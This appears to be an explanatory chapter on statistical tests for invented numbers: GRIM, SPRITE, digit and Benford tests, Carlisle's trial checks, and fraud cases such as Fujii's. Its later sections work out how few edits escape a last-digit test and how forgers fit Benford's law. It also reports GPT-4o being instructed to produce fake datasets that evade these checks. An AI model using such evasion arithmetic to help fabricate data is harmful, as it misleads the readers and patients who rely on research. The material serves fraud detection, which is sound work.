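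A company can choose for each task whether the guard blocks or only warns. A payment to the wrong account can cost the whole invoice, whereas withholding a payment leads to a phone call and perhaps a day's delay, so the guard should block it. If the agent is only listing suppliers to ask for quotes, one wrong entry wastes an email, and it makes more sense to show the list with a warning. When the guard blocks, somebody has to deal with the unanswered requests. Under the new faults, 81 of every 100 requests went unanswered, and staff who get that many without a quick way to resolve them will soon want to switch the guard off.

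## How do statistical tests catch invented numbers?

When investigators have no reliable second copy to check a value against, they can still test whether a set of numbers resembles real data. Most of these tests come from people who suspected scientific fraud but had only the published article, because scientists often ignore or refuse requests for their data. Some invented numbers are arithmetically impossible, and others vary too little, too much or in the wrong pattern, because people are poor at imitating chance.

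Some of the tests need only summary figures, such as an average. Others need the raw data, meaning the individual records behind those figures.

### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose a report gives an average of 3.47 for 25 employees' ratings of a supplier, each a whole number from 1 to 5. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 25 × 3.47 is 86.75. The nearest possible totals, 86 and 87, give averages of 3.44 and 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings can average 3.47.

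*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) made this into a general method. The investigator multiplies the reported average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides that by the number of people, and checks whether the result matches the reported average when rounded to the same number of decimal places.

The test works best on small groups. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so an average with randomly chosen decimals has a 75% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%. With 100 people every average passes, because every pair of decimals can occur (a total of 347, for example, gives 3.47). Checking several averages helps when the group is larger. If an article about 75 people contains six averages with randomly chosen decimals, there is an 82% chance that at least one will fail.

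Brown and Heathers searched 260 recent psychology articles and found 71 that they could check with the GRIM test. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. About half of the testable articles failed, which is probably far too many for fraud to be the usual explanation. A failed GRIM test is therefore good evidence that a figure is wrong but poor evidence that someone invented it.

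The test also gives false alarms if the investigator misunderstands the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) says the investigator must know that the values are whole numbers, that the reported average is a plain average, how many values there are, how many decimals the author reported, and how the author rounded. Ages often cause trouble because some researchers record them in fractions of a year. In a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic treated each person's score as one rating when it combined two or three. If the 25 employees had each answered three questions, there would be 75 ratings, and 3.47 would be possible because 260/75 rounds to it.

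*Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of these methods, also describes GRIMMER, which extends the idea to the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely values spread around their average. Suppose the report gives an average of 3.48 and an SD of 1.20. The squares of the 25 ratings must also add up to a whole number. A total of 337 gives an SD of 1.19 and a total of 338 gives 1.21, so an SD of 1.20 is impossible.

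### Rebuilding the data behind an average

Figures that pass these tests may still imply very odd data. Heathers, Anaya and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, describe SPRITE, a program that searches for data that could have produced a reported average and SD:

1. It creates a random set of values with the right average.
2. It picks two values, raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The average stays the same but the SD may change.
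3. It repeats this, moving towards the reported SD, until it reaches the SD or gives up.

Suppose five ratings average 3 with an SD of 1.58. The program might start from 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, which has an SD of 1. Lowering one 2 and raising one 4 by one point each gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which has the right SD. The investigator runs the program many times to get a range of possible datasets and can then judge whether any of them is believable.

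Heathers and colleagues tried SPRITE on an article from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, which reported that 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each at lunch, with an SD of 19.9. SPRITE found no solution unless some children took about 40 carrots. With that maximum, nearly every child had to take either none or about 40, and more natural-looking solutions required some children to take even more. The lab later explained that these were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, and that the children were aged 3 to 5, not 8 to 11. SPRITE had found a real problem, but this correction made the numbers more plausible. The journal eventually retracted the article, officially because of its funding statement.

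Another article from the lab contained a contradiction that anyone could check by hand. It reported that 77% of men rated steak 4 or 5 as a comfort food, on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the men's average rating was 3.2. The lowest share that rounds to 77% is 76.5%. Even if all of those men chose 4 and all the others chose 1, the average would be

0.765 × 4 + 0.235 × 1 ≈ 3.3

so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

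SPRITE also works on large groups, but the user must supply the lowest and highest values allowed, and a wrong limit can make honest data look impossible. Because SPRITE searches at random, a failed search doesn't prove that no matching dataset exists. Heathers and colleagues recommend confirming such results with CORVIDS, a slower program that finds every matching dataset.

### Last digits and first digits

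Investigators who have the raw data can examine the digits themselves. In a set of measurements, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about 10% of the time, if the values cover a range much wider than ten steps of the last digit and nobody has rounded them. People's weights in kilograms to one decimal place meet this condition, because they cover hundreds of possible values. The number of children in a family doesn't, and neither do shop prices, which often end in 9.

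The chi-square test measures how far the digits depart from uniform:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the number of times a digit appears, E is the number expected, and Σ means adding up the results for all ten digits. If a file contains 200 weights, each last digit should appear about 20 times.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 38 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 33 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 13 |

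The digit 0 contributes (38 − 20)²/20 = 16.2, and the total is 32.1. If all digits were equally likely, the total would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time and 27.9 only 0.1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. But there are too many 0s and 5s, which a nurse who rounds to the nearest half kilogram would also produce. If the same nurses weighed two groups of patients in the file, the investigator can compare the groups. Rounding should affect both equally, whereas someone who invented the data for one group may have favoured different digits.

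John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, found a more extreme pattern in one trial. It reported 32 rates, such as 26 or 66 patients out of 100, and the number of patients was even every time (Carlisle, 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). If odd and even numbers are equally likely and the rates are independent, the chance that all 32 are even is 1 in 2³², or about one in 4 billion.

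First digits are not uniform. In many kinds of data they follow Benford's law, which gives the share of values that begin with digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of values should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9. The reason is easiest to see with something that grows by a steady percentage, such as a company's sales. Sales have to double to get from $1,000 to $2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from $9,000 to $10,000, so they spend much longer beginning with a 1 than with a 9. According to Crone and Green, Benford collected 20,229 values from 22 fields, including river lengths and population sizes, and found that the law fitted them well.

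Under Benford's law, about 46 of 1,000 invoices should begin with a 9. If 90 do, that digit alone adds about 43 to the χ² statistic, well above the 5% threshold of 15.5 for all nine digits together. The extra 9s could come from an employee inventing invoices just below a $10,000 approval limit, or from a supplier that charges a standard fee of $950.

Benford's law only fits data that covers a wide range, ideally from 1 to 100,000, and Crone and Green say a test needs at least 250 values. The law doesn't fit adult heights in centimetres, which nearly all begin with 1, or other measurements that cluster around an average. Assigned numbers, such as bank account numbers, can't be expected to follow it either. Experiments on whether the test catches invented numbers have had mixed results. Meaningless random numbers that people made up for researchers passed the test, but it detected invented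 numbers that were supposed to mean something, such as the results of a statistical analysis.

### Copied rows and blocks

Inventing thousands of values is tedious, so some fabricators copy some instead. To look for copying, Carlisle colours the cells of a spreadsheet by value, sorts the rows in different ways, and plots each column in its original order to find sequences that repeat.

Suppose a column lists the ages of 100 patients, with 20 possible ages that are all equally common. The chance that one run of six ages matches another is 1 in 20⁶, or 1 in 64 million. The column has about 4,500 pairs of runs, so the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 14,000. Real ages are not equally common, which makes repeats more likely, so Carlisle shuffles the actual values thousands of times and counts how often a similar repeat appears.

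This kind of check exposed one of the clearest cases of fabricated raw data, in a trial that *Anaesthesia* had provisionally accepted. Carlisle had spent hours editing the paper before he noticed, at the fourth revision, that columns for one group of patients contained repeated sequences of numbers. The researchers said that a medical student, whom they had not credited, had made the data up for them.

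Copying can be hard to spot even when someone is looking for it. *Anaesthesia* published another trial in March 2019 and asked for its raw data the same month. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle saw its many copied blocks only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. In another case, three trials submitted by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. Carlisle discovered this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

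Repeated rows also helped expose Diederik Stapel, a well-known Dutch psychologist who gave his students and colleagues data he said he had collected. Crone and Green recount that three young researchers noticed many duplicate rows, among other oddities, and reported him. An inquiry found that he had fabricated data for 55 of his own publications and ten students' doctoral theses.

### Too little variation and missing correlations

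Someone who invents data may choose values near the average and forget to include the occasional extreme one, which makes the SD too small. Suppose 30 genuine price quotes for a part have an SD of $4, and 30 later ones have an SD of $2. If the quotes follow a bell curve, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. The drop may still have an innocent cause, such as a new contract that fixes prices more tightly.

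Reported SDs can also be suspiciously similar. In random samples of 15 people from a population with an SD of 25, each sample's SD typically differs from 25 by about 5. Three such samples would have SDs within 0.2 of one another only about once in 2,000 attempts. To test a real article, an investigator simulates the study many times and counts how often the simulated SDs are as similar as the reported ones.

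Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, used this method on articles by two psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters. According to Crone and Green, the averages in Sanna's article were quite different but the standard deviations were almost identical. In 100,000 simulations, standard deviations as similar as Sanna's appeared about 15 times, and as similar as Smeesters's about 21 times. Both men left their posts. Sanna had five papers retracted. Smeesters admitted omitting data to get the results he wanted, but said a home computer failure had destroyed the originals. Crone and Green found no later uses of the method, so its record consists of two articles that had already looked suspicious for other reasons.

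Invented columns can each look realistic but have unrealistic relationships between them. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a fabricator who fills in heights first and weights afterwards may forget this. The correlation measures such a relationship, and is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Suppose the correlation between height and weight is usually 0.5, but is 0.02 in a file of 50 patients. The standard calculation converts each correlation *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which gives 0.549 and 0.020. It then divides the difference by 1/√(50 − 3), or 0.146, for a result of 3.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about three of every 10,000 such files.

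In one study that Crone and Green describe, researchers asked people to fabricate data for a well-known psychology experiment and compared it with data from real repetitions of that experiment. Correlations varied far more in the fabricated data than in the real data, so a correlation that is too strong can be as suspicious as one that is missing. Comparing correlations this way requires raw data from several comparable studies to establish which correlations are normal.

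### Carlisle's test of trial groups

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients to groups by chance and gives each group a different treatment. Before treatment starts, the groups should differ in traits such as age and weight as much as chance alone would make them. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* explains that fabricators often make the groups too similar in order to satisfy reviewers. Others make them too different because they misjudge how random data behaves.

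Carlisle's method checks this with the summary figures that most articles report:

1. For each measurement taken before treatment, it calculates a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the reported one. A p-value near 1 means that the groups are very alike.
2. It converts each p-value to a z-score, the corresponding position on a standard bell curve.
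3. It adds up the z-scores, divides by the square root of their number, and converts the result back to a single p-value for the trial.

Suppose a trial reports five measurements with p-values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88. None of these is remarkable alone. Their z-scores are 1.28, 1.64, 1.04, 1.41 and 1.18, which add up to 6.55. Dividing by √5 gives 2.93, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.998. The groups would be this alike by chance in only about one in 600 trials.

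This calculation assumes that the five measurements are independent. If the groups happen to have similar average heights, they will probably have similar average weights too, so the second similarity adds little evidence. In *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, Proschan and Shaw (2020) measured this effect using a related test. With ten measurements and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, a test designed to raise false alarms in 5% of honest trials raises them in 15%. With 100 measurements, it raises them in 54%.

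Proschan and Shaw applied their test to a trial by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, who reported giving one of three doses of a sedative to 24 dogs. They compared two groups of eight dogs on eight measurements by adding up the squares of the z-scores. Chance should make the total about 8 on average, but it was 0.26. The probability of such a low total depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

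| Correlation between measurements | Probability of groups this alike |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.9 between every pair | 0.0055, or about 1 in 180 |
| Perfect | 0.14, or about 1 in 7 |

Proschan and Shaw think even 0.9 is unrealistically high, so they conclude that the trial deserved further investigation. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* instead drops the theoretical assumption and compares the p-values with those from many genuine trials.

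Rounding also makes groups look too similar. Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, give the example of a trial with 200 patients in each group, an average age of 50 and an SD of 10. If a journal prints average ages as whole numbers, the two averages will often be identical, which gives a p-value of 1. By calculation, this would happen about 37% of the time (Levayer and colleagues say about 70%), whereas unrounded averages would give a p-value above 0.99 only 1% of the time. Carlisle's software uses simulation to allow for rounding. Proschan and Shaw appear to have treated the printed averages as exact, and four of the eight averages were identical in the two groups of dogs, so their calculation probably overstates the evidence somewhat.

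Reporting errors can make groups look more different than they are. Some articles report the standard error but label it as the standard deviation (SD). The standard error is the SD divided by the square root of the number of patients. In a group of 100, it is a tenth of the SD, so the wrong label makes an ordinary difference between groups look ten times too large.

Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials from all fields of medicine. By chance, the groups' baseline values should have been too alike in 5% of trials and too different in another 5%, but the figures were 7.9% and 18.3%. Allowing for possible confusion between the SD and the standard error reduced the total share of extreme results from 26.2% to 20.6%. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all measurements reduced it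 to 17.1%, and a correlation of 0.8 to 9.2%, although few trials would have correlations that high throughout. An extreme result in a single trial is therefore a good reason to ask for the raw data but not enough to accuse anyone.

A normal result doesn't prove that a trial is genuine, either. Levayer and colleagues tested 167 trials of spinal treatments and found roughly the results that chance would produce. They suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine, but acknowledged that the method would not detect changes to the results of a trial that really took place. A later reassessment, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, objects to concluding from published figures alone that fraud did or did not occur. It argues that figures can show that something is wrong, but that finding out why requires an investigation.

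### How summary figures exposed Fujii

Colleagues had doubted Fujii's work long before anyone ran such a test. Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught* recounts that in 2000 three anaesthetists wrote to *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that his data was "incredibly nice". The journal published their letter with a reply from Fujii, then published 11 more of his papers. One of the three also alerted the US Food and Drug Administration but never heard back.

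In 2010, an editorial in *Anaesthesia* questioned Fujii's work again. Carlisle wrote in to complain that Fujii's results were still distorting the evidence, and the editor challenged him to analyse them. Carlisle, who had no special training in statistics, took 168 of Fujii's trials and compared the patients' characteristics before treatment, as well as results such as side effects, with what chance should have produced. For some of the findings, he put the odds that they came from real experiments at around 1 in 10³³.

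The number of trials made the case much stronger. The dog trial alone could be a coincidence if its measurements were highly correlated, but correlation within a trial can't explain why the groups were too alike in one trial after another. Carlisle published the analysis in 2012, and an inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists reported a few months later. The inquiry concluded that Fujii had faked 172 papers (Dyer, 2012, *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*). It also found that he had never seen the patients he described or given them the drugs (Akst, *Anesthesiologist Fabricates 172 Papers*).

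### What raw data added

Carlisle was worried about false data, so he checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He analysed the summary figures of every trial and obtained raw data for 153. His audit appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2021.

| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data available | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
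| Summary figures only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

"False data" includes copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. Carlisle called a trial a zombie if he thought false data had fatally flawed it, because the authors had either lied or been incompetent. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, write that 44% of the trials contained false data and 26% contained fabricated data. But the 26% is the share of trials that Carlisle judged fatally flawed, not the share in which he found that someone had invented data.

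The 153 trials were not a random sample either. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for raw data only when something looked suspicious. After that, the journal routinely asked for it for trials from seven countries that submitted many. The 44% therefore can't be applied to medical research in general. But suspicion alone doesn't explain the high rate, because 8 of 16 spreadsheets contained false data under the first policy and 59 of 137 (43%) did under the second.

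Of the 73 trials that had false data, only 12 had a p-value below 0.01 when Carlisle tested the summary figures for differences between the groups before treatment. A journal that used that threshold to choose which trials to investigate would have missed the other 61, so the sensitivity was about 16%. The threshold flagged 25 of the 526 trials, and about half of those had false data, which is a good rate for a first check that takes little work. The real sensitivity may be lower, because some of the 373 trials without raw data probably contained false data that nobody detected.

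Raw data helps so much because there is more of it. A typical article reported five measurements taken before treatment, or about ten averages and SDs for each group of patients. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle could rarely tell whether an individual value was true, but he could look for patterns across thousands of them.

The audit's main weakness is that it depends on one person's judgement. Carlisle knew who had written each trial and where they worked, and he says he was less inclined to believe authors who had submitted a zombie before. He also sometimes missed false data until a second or third look. The work was slow too, and one spreadsheet took him more than 24 hours.

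### Which kinds of tampering the tests detect

Most of these tests check for invented or copied data, but an attacker who edits only a few true values leaves most of the genuine patterns in place.

| Test | Inventing whole records or figures | Copying | Rounding | Editing a few true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM and GRIMMER | Invented averages or SDs in small groups | No | Unusual rounding can cause false alarms | Only if someone edits the average itself |
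| SPRITE | Invented figures that imply strange data | No | Can cause false alarms | Rarely |
| Last digits | Yes, with enough values | Only if a few values recur many times | Yes | No |
| Benford's law | Yes, in data with a wide range | Rarely | Only if it is coarse | No |
| Repeated rows and sequences | Only if the inventor repeats values | Yes | Can cause false alarms | No |
| SDs too small or too alike | Yes | If one group is a copy of another | Can make SDs look alike | No |
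| Unusual correlations | Yes | No, if whole rows are copied | No | Rarely |
| Carlisle's method | Yes, in randomised groups | If one group is a copy of another | Can cause false alarms | No |

Someone who invents data carefully can pass several of these tests at once. Mo and colleagues point out that GRIM and SPRITE won't detect fabricated patients if the patients' data is plausible and the author calculates the averages correctly.

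A last-digit test can miss a small number of edits in a large table. Suppose the supplier table has 10,000 prices with uniform last digits, so each digit appears about 1,000 times. An intruder changes 50 prices so that each new price ends in 0. On average, 1,045 prices will then end in 0 and 995 in each other digit, which adds only about 2 to the test's χ² statistic. χ² averages 9 for an unaltered table and must reach 16.9 to raise an alarm, so the test would probably miss the edits. If the same 50 edits were in a list of 100 prices, χ² would be about 225.

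## How well do those tests work on operational records?

Companies and public bodies run the same tests on invoices, daily counts and other operational records, but they seldom publish what they found when they investigated the flagged records. One exception is *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection* (Bosnjak, Dahm and colleagues, 2024), which examined billing by 907 test centres in a German city of about a million people.

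Germany paid for rapid tests out of taxes, and some centres billed for tests they had never carried out. From April 2021 to August 2022, each centre had to report its daily number of tests and of positive results. Bosnjak and colleagues applied four tests to these figures:

- High volume: the centre was in the top 10% of its type (pharmacy, medical practice or private centre) for average tests per day.
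- Few positives: its share of positive results was significantly low, after allowing for the week and the type of centre. A fraudster has good reason to invent negative results, because a positive one led to restrictions on the person tested.
- First digits: among centres with at least 30 days of data, its daily counts were in the 10% that fitted Benford's law worst.
- Last digits: its daily counts were in the 10% with the most uneven last digits, again among centres with enough data.

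Three of these tests would have flagged a tenth of the eligible centres even if every centre had been honest, so the number of flags doesn't indicate how much fraud there was.

The city's health authority already suspected 93 centres because of tip-offs, police investigations or odd figures. The four tests flagged between 8.6% (last digits) and 24.7% (high volume) of them. Some overlap was inevitable, since the authority itself treated very high volumes and few positives as suspicious. Among the 457 private centres, which included nearly all the suspected ones, the digit tests flagged suspected centres about as often as the others. The last-digit test flagged 7.9% of each group, and the Benford's law test flagged 11.2% of the suspected centres and 12.0% of the others.

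Low agreement could mean that the tests were useless or that they found different cases, so the authority investigated the newly flagged centres. It looked for innocent explanations, such as long opening hours, many testing booths or a fixed number of appointments each day, and checked complaints and information from other investigators.

| Test | Centres flagged | Newly flagged | Suspicion corroborated | Share of newly flagged |
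|---|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | 91 | 68 | 23 | 34% |
| Few positives | 88 | 71 | 27 | 38% |
| First digits | 67 | 57 | 12 | 21% |
| Last digits | 52 | 44 | 18 | 41% |
| At least one test | 225 | 178 | 49 | 28% |
| At least two tests | 61 | 52 | 25 | 48% |

Bosnjak and colleagues give lower percentages: 34.6% for last digits, 21.8% for at least one test and 41.0% for at least two. Their figures are lower because they divided by all the flagged centres, including those the authority already suspected, which could not count as new discoveries.

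A hit rate of nearly one in two is very good for a search through billing data, and requiring two tests to agree clearly helped. The last-digit test had the lowest overlap with existing suspicion and the best hit rate of any single test, so it found different cases. Benford's law did worst, perhaps because it requires a wide range of numbers and many centres had similar numbers every day.

"Corroborated" here means that the health authority still suspected fraud after looking into the centre, not that a court convicted anyone. The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody gave the same scrutiny to the 636 centres that neither the tests nor the authority had picked out. If 10% of those centres were fraudulent, the tests found 49 of about 113 previously unsuspected frauds, or 43%. If 28% were, the tests did no better than choosing centres at random. The study therefore can't establish the tests'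 sensitivity, although its abstract uses "sensitivity" to mean the overlap with existing suspicion.

### Comparing sites with one another

Large clinical trials recruit patients at many hospitals, and the organisers can compare the hospitals' data while the trial is running. This method, called central statistical monitoring, assumes that hospitals following the same instructions should produce broadly similar data, so a hospital whose data differ from the rest in many ways deserves a visit.

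One version runs every applicable test on every site and combines the p-values into a single score. The review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the combination as a weighted geometric mean. For example, two equally weighted tests with p-values of 0.01 and 0.0001 have a geometric mean of 0.001. Software then calculates how unusual that mean is and reports the result on a logarithmic scale, where a score of 1.3 corresponds to an overall p-value of 0.05 and a score of 4 to 0.0001.

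de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried this on a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s, with 7,040 patients at 60 sites. One site had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real but never received the trial drugs. The analyst didn't know which site it was or what had happened there. After 838 tests per site, the software flagged five sites and ranked the fraudulent one second, with a score of 4.14. Its patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied far too little, and it had reported no minor side effects.

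The top-ranked site's score of 5.0 had an innocent explanation, since its patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere. The other three flagged sites scored between 1.46 and 1.55. With 60 sites and a 5% threshold, about three should be flagged by chance alone, so those results are unremarkable.

The software could have flagged the fraudulent site in May 1991, using only a quarter of the site's eventual data. The trial's organisers became suspicious enough to order a statistical review in June 1992, and confirmed the fraud a year later. However, de Viron and colleagues used a cleaned-up database, which may have made the task easier, and most of them worked for the company that makes the software. They also warn that the method can fail when more than about 20% of the data is contaminated, because the bad sites then influence what looks normal.

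A single known fraud is a small test, and there are few others. Fronc and colleagues list 13 papers on established methods, but only three used unmodified trial data with known fraud, and two of those three analysed this same stroke trial.

*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) provides the comparison that the German study lacked. In another large trial, a senior monitor visited 12 sites chosen for their statistical scores and 9 others, most of them low scorers chosen because local staff thought they might have problems. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 sites and 2 of the 9. Most were minor sloppiness, so the result supports using the statistics to choose which sites to visit but is little evidence of whether they detect fraud.

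### Unusual spread

Digit tests may do worse when people invent numbers more carefully than they would for a day's billing. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared 28 datasets that people had invented for a psychology experiment with 21 presumably genuine ones. Digit tests did no better than chance. When the raw data was available, results from tests of variation, relationships between variables and implausibly large effects ranged from fairly good to excellent. Even so, the paper argues against running such tests automatically on a wide scale.

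*Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (Hujoel and Hujoel, 2026) introduces a test of variation that needs only published averages and standard deviations. For each group of patients, the test divides the standard deviation of the results by their average. It then compares the treatment group's ratio with the control group's, and flags the trial if the difference is statistically significant and larger than nearly all the differences seen in 175 diabetes trials. In practice, one group's ratio has to be less than 58% or more than 160% of the other's.

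Sensitivity was measured by simulating a crude fraud in which a cheat deletes the records of the treatment-group patients with the worst results and replaces them with copies of the record with the best result.

| Share of the treatment group replaced | Trials flagged, 20 patients per group | Trials flagged, 250 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–8% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 35% | 10.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 10.5% |
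| 80% | 90% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 85% |

In large trials, the test raises very few false alarms but misses most frauds until the cheat has replaced more than 80% of the group's results. It does worse than in small trials, probably because the best of 250 results is more extreme than the best of 20, so copies of it lie far from the remaining genuine values and keep the overall spread wide.

Events that involve no tampering can also trigger the test. In a deliberately extreme simulation, the 20% of control patients with the worst results dropped out, and the false-alarm rate rose to 11% in large trials and 17% in small ones.

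Hujoel and Hujoel then applied the test to 226 real diabetes trials, and it flagged 19, or about 8%. They found at least one further concern in 18 of the 19. But in 13 the concerns included an unsuitable or unnamed statistical method, which is weak evidence of false data. The flagged trials also tended to be small, and the test quite often flags small trials with genuine data, so some of the 19 are probably false alarms. The test did flag a 2009 trial by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, whose misconduct came to light partly because a reader thought one of his standard deviations was too small.

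### Why a few edits escape

The intruder altered only 0.5% of the records in the supplier table, a much smaller share than in any of these simulations, so the last-digit test would probably miss the edits. A general formula shows when the test would detect them.

Suppose a table has *N* prices with evenly distributed last digits, and an intruder picks a share *f* of them and makes each one end in 0. The share of prices ending in 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9*f*, while the share for every other digit falls to 0.1 − 0.1*f*. On average, this adds the following amount to the χ² statistic:

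*N* × [(0.9*f*)² / 0.1 + 9 × (0.1*f*)² / 0.1] = 9*Nf*²

For 50 edits among 10,000 prices, *f* is 0.005 and the tampering adds 2.25 to the expected test statistic. The statistic then has about a 14% chance of exceeding the alarm threshold of 16.9, compared with 5% for an unaltered table.

Suppose that all 50 edits are among 200 prices entered by one clerk, and the company tests those 200 separately. The share *f* is then 0.25, and the tampering adds 112.5. Detection is almost certain because the other 9,800 prices, all sound, no longer dilute the edits.

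If *k* is the number of edits, the formula becomes 9*k*²/*N*, so the number of edits an intruder can hide grows with the square root of the size of the table. An 80% chance of raising an alarm takes about 132 edits among 10,000 prices but only about 19 among 200. Collecting more records therefore helps only if the number of false records grows too, as it would with a clerk who invents prices every week.

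Testing records by source is therefore better than testing the whole table at once, but it produces more false alarms. If 50 clerks each entered 200 prices, 50 tests at the 5% level would raise about 2.5 false alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The company can cut that chance to about 5% by raising the threshold from 16.9 to 27.9, which a sound set of prices exceeds only once in 1,000 tests. The clerk with 50 edits would still stand out, but the number of edits needed for an 80% chance of detection would rise from 19 to about 25.

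A higher threshold doesn't remove false alarms that come from real differences between clerks. One clerk may deal mostly with suppliers that quote in whole dollars, just as one hospital in the stroke trial had older patients. More data makes such a difference more statistically significant. The company should compare each clerk with others who handle similar suppliers, or with the same clerk's earlier entries, instead of assuming that every digit is equally common.

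Testing by source also requires a guess about how the tampering was done. An intruder who makes one edit in each clerk's records adds only 0.045 to each clerk's χ² statistic, so the tests will find nothing. If the intruder made all 50 edits from one stolen login on one night, grouping the changes by login or by date would put them in the same group. But each additional way of grouping the records adds more tests and more false alarms.

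Even these odds assume that the intruder doesn't choose the final digits of the new prices at random. If those digits are random, the edits add nothing to the statistic, however the company groups the records. The test also doesn't apply to account numbers.

### Forgers who know the tests

Benford's law is now well known, so fraudsters can choose first digits that fit it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) considers traders who might do this when falsifying the values they declare to customs. In the paper's model, the forger draws the first digit from Benford's law and invents the rest separately. With 500 values and a false-positive rate of 1%, the usual first-digit test flagged about 1% of the forged datasets, which is no better than chance.

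The later digits can still expose the forger, because Benford's law also applies to them. The second digit should be 0 about 12.0% of the time and 9 about 8.5% of the time, and the later digits should depend slightly on the first. Someone who makes all the later digits equally likely will not reproduce these patterns. Barabesi and colleagues built tests that examine only the digits after the first, such as the 731 in a declared value of €4,731. A combination of two such tests caught this kind of forger about 55% of the time. For other ways of inventing the digits, the combination's detection rate ranged from 8% to more than 99%.

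These tests need precise values. When Barabesi and colleagues cut untampered values to two significant digits, so that €4,731 became €4,700, the combined test flagged every dataset. With four or more digits, the false alarm rate stayed at about 1%. An investigator can correct for rounding by simulating untampered data with the same number of digits as the real data, but this makes the test somewhat less sensitive.

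Barabesi and colleagues also examined two traders whom customs investigators in an EU country considered suspicious. The first digits of both traders' values fitted Benford's law well. For one trader, with 290 distinct values, the new tests gave p-values well below 0.01, one of them below 0.0001. For the other, with 2,298 values, the combined test gave a p-value of about 0.004, but this trader dealt in a narrow range of goods, so Benford's law may not apply. The researchers recommend further checks and don't claim that either trader committed fraud.

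### Data invented by AI

A forger who doesn't understand the statistics can now have a language model produce a whole dataset. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 datasets that GPT-4o invented in November 2024 for fictional eye studies. Of 304 checks on these datasets, 34% found signs of fabrication. Some patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, first appointments fell on weekends, and variables that should have been related had correlations below 0.1.

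The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these faults. Only 4.6% of the checks on the next 12 datasets found anything. Four datasets passed as authentic, but eight still had some suspicious feature, such as an odd distribution. This is a severe test of the checks, because the datasets were made with full knowledge of them.

Newer models can generate records that match the summary figures they are given very closely, but they are less reliable on the relationships between variables. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models summary figures for 1,000 real patients with hip fractures and asked for artificial records. Their purpose was legitimate, since such records let researchers prepare an analysis without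 access to private ones. They gave the models averages, standard deviations, minimums and maximums, but no correlations, and asked for plausible relationships between variables. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages and standard deviations almost exactly. The correlations were as follows.

| Relationship | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of therapy and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
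| Independence in daily life at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Wait for therapy and wait for surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

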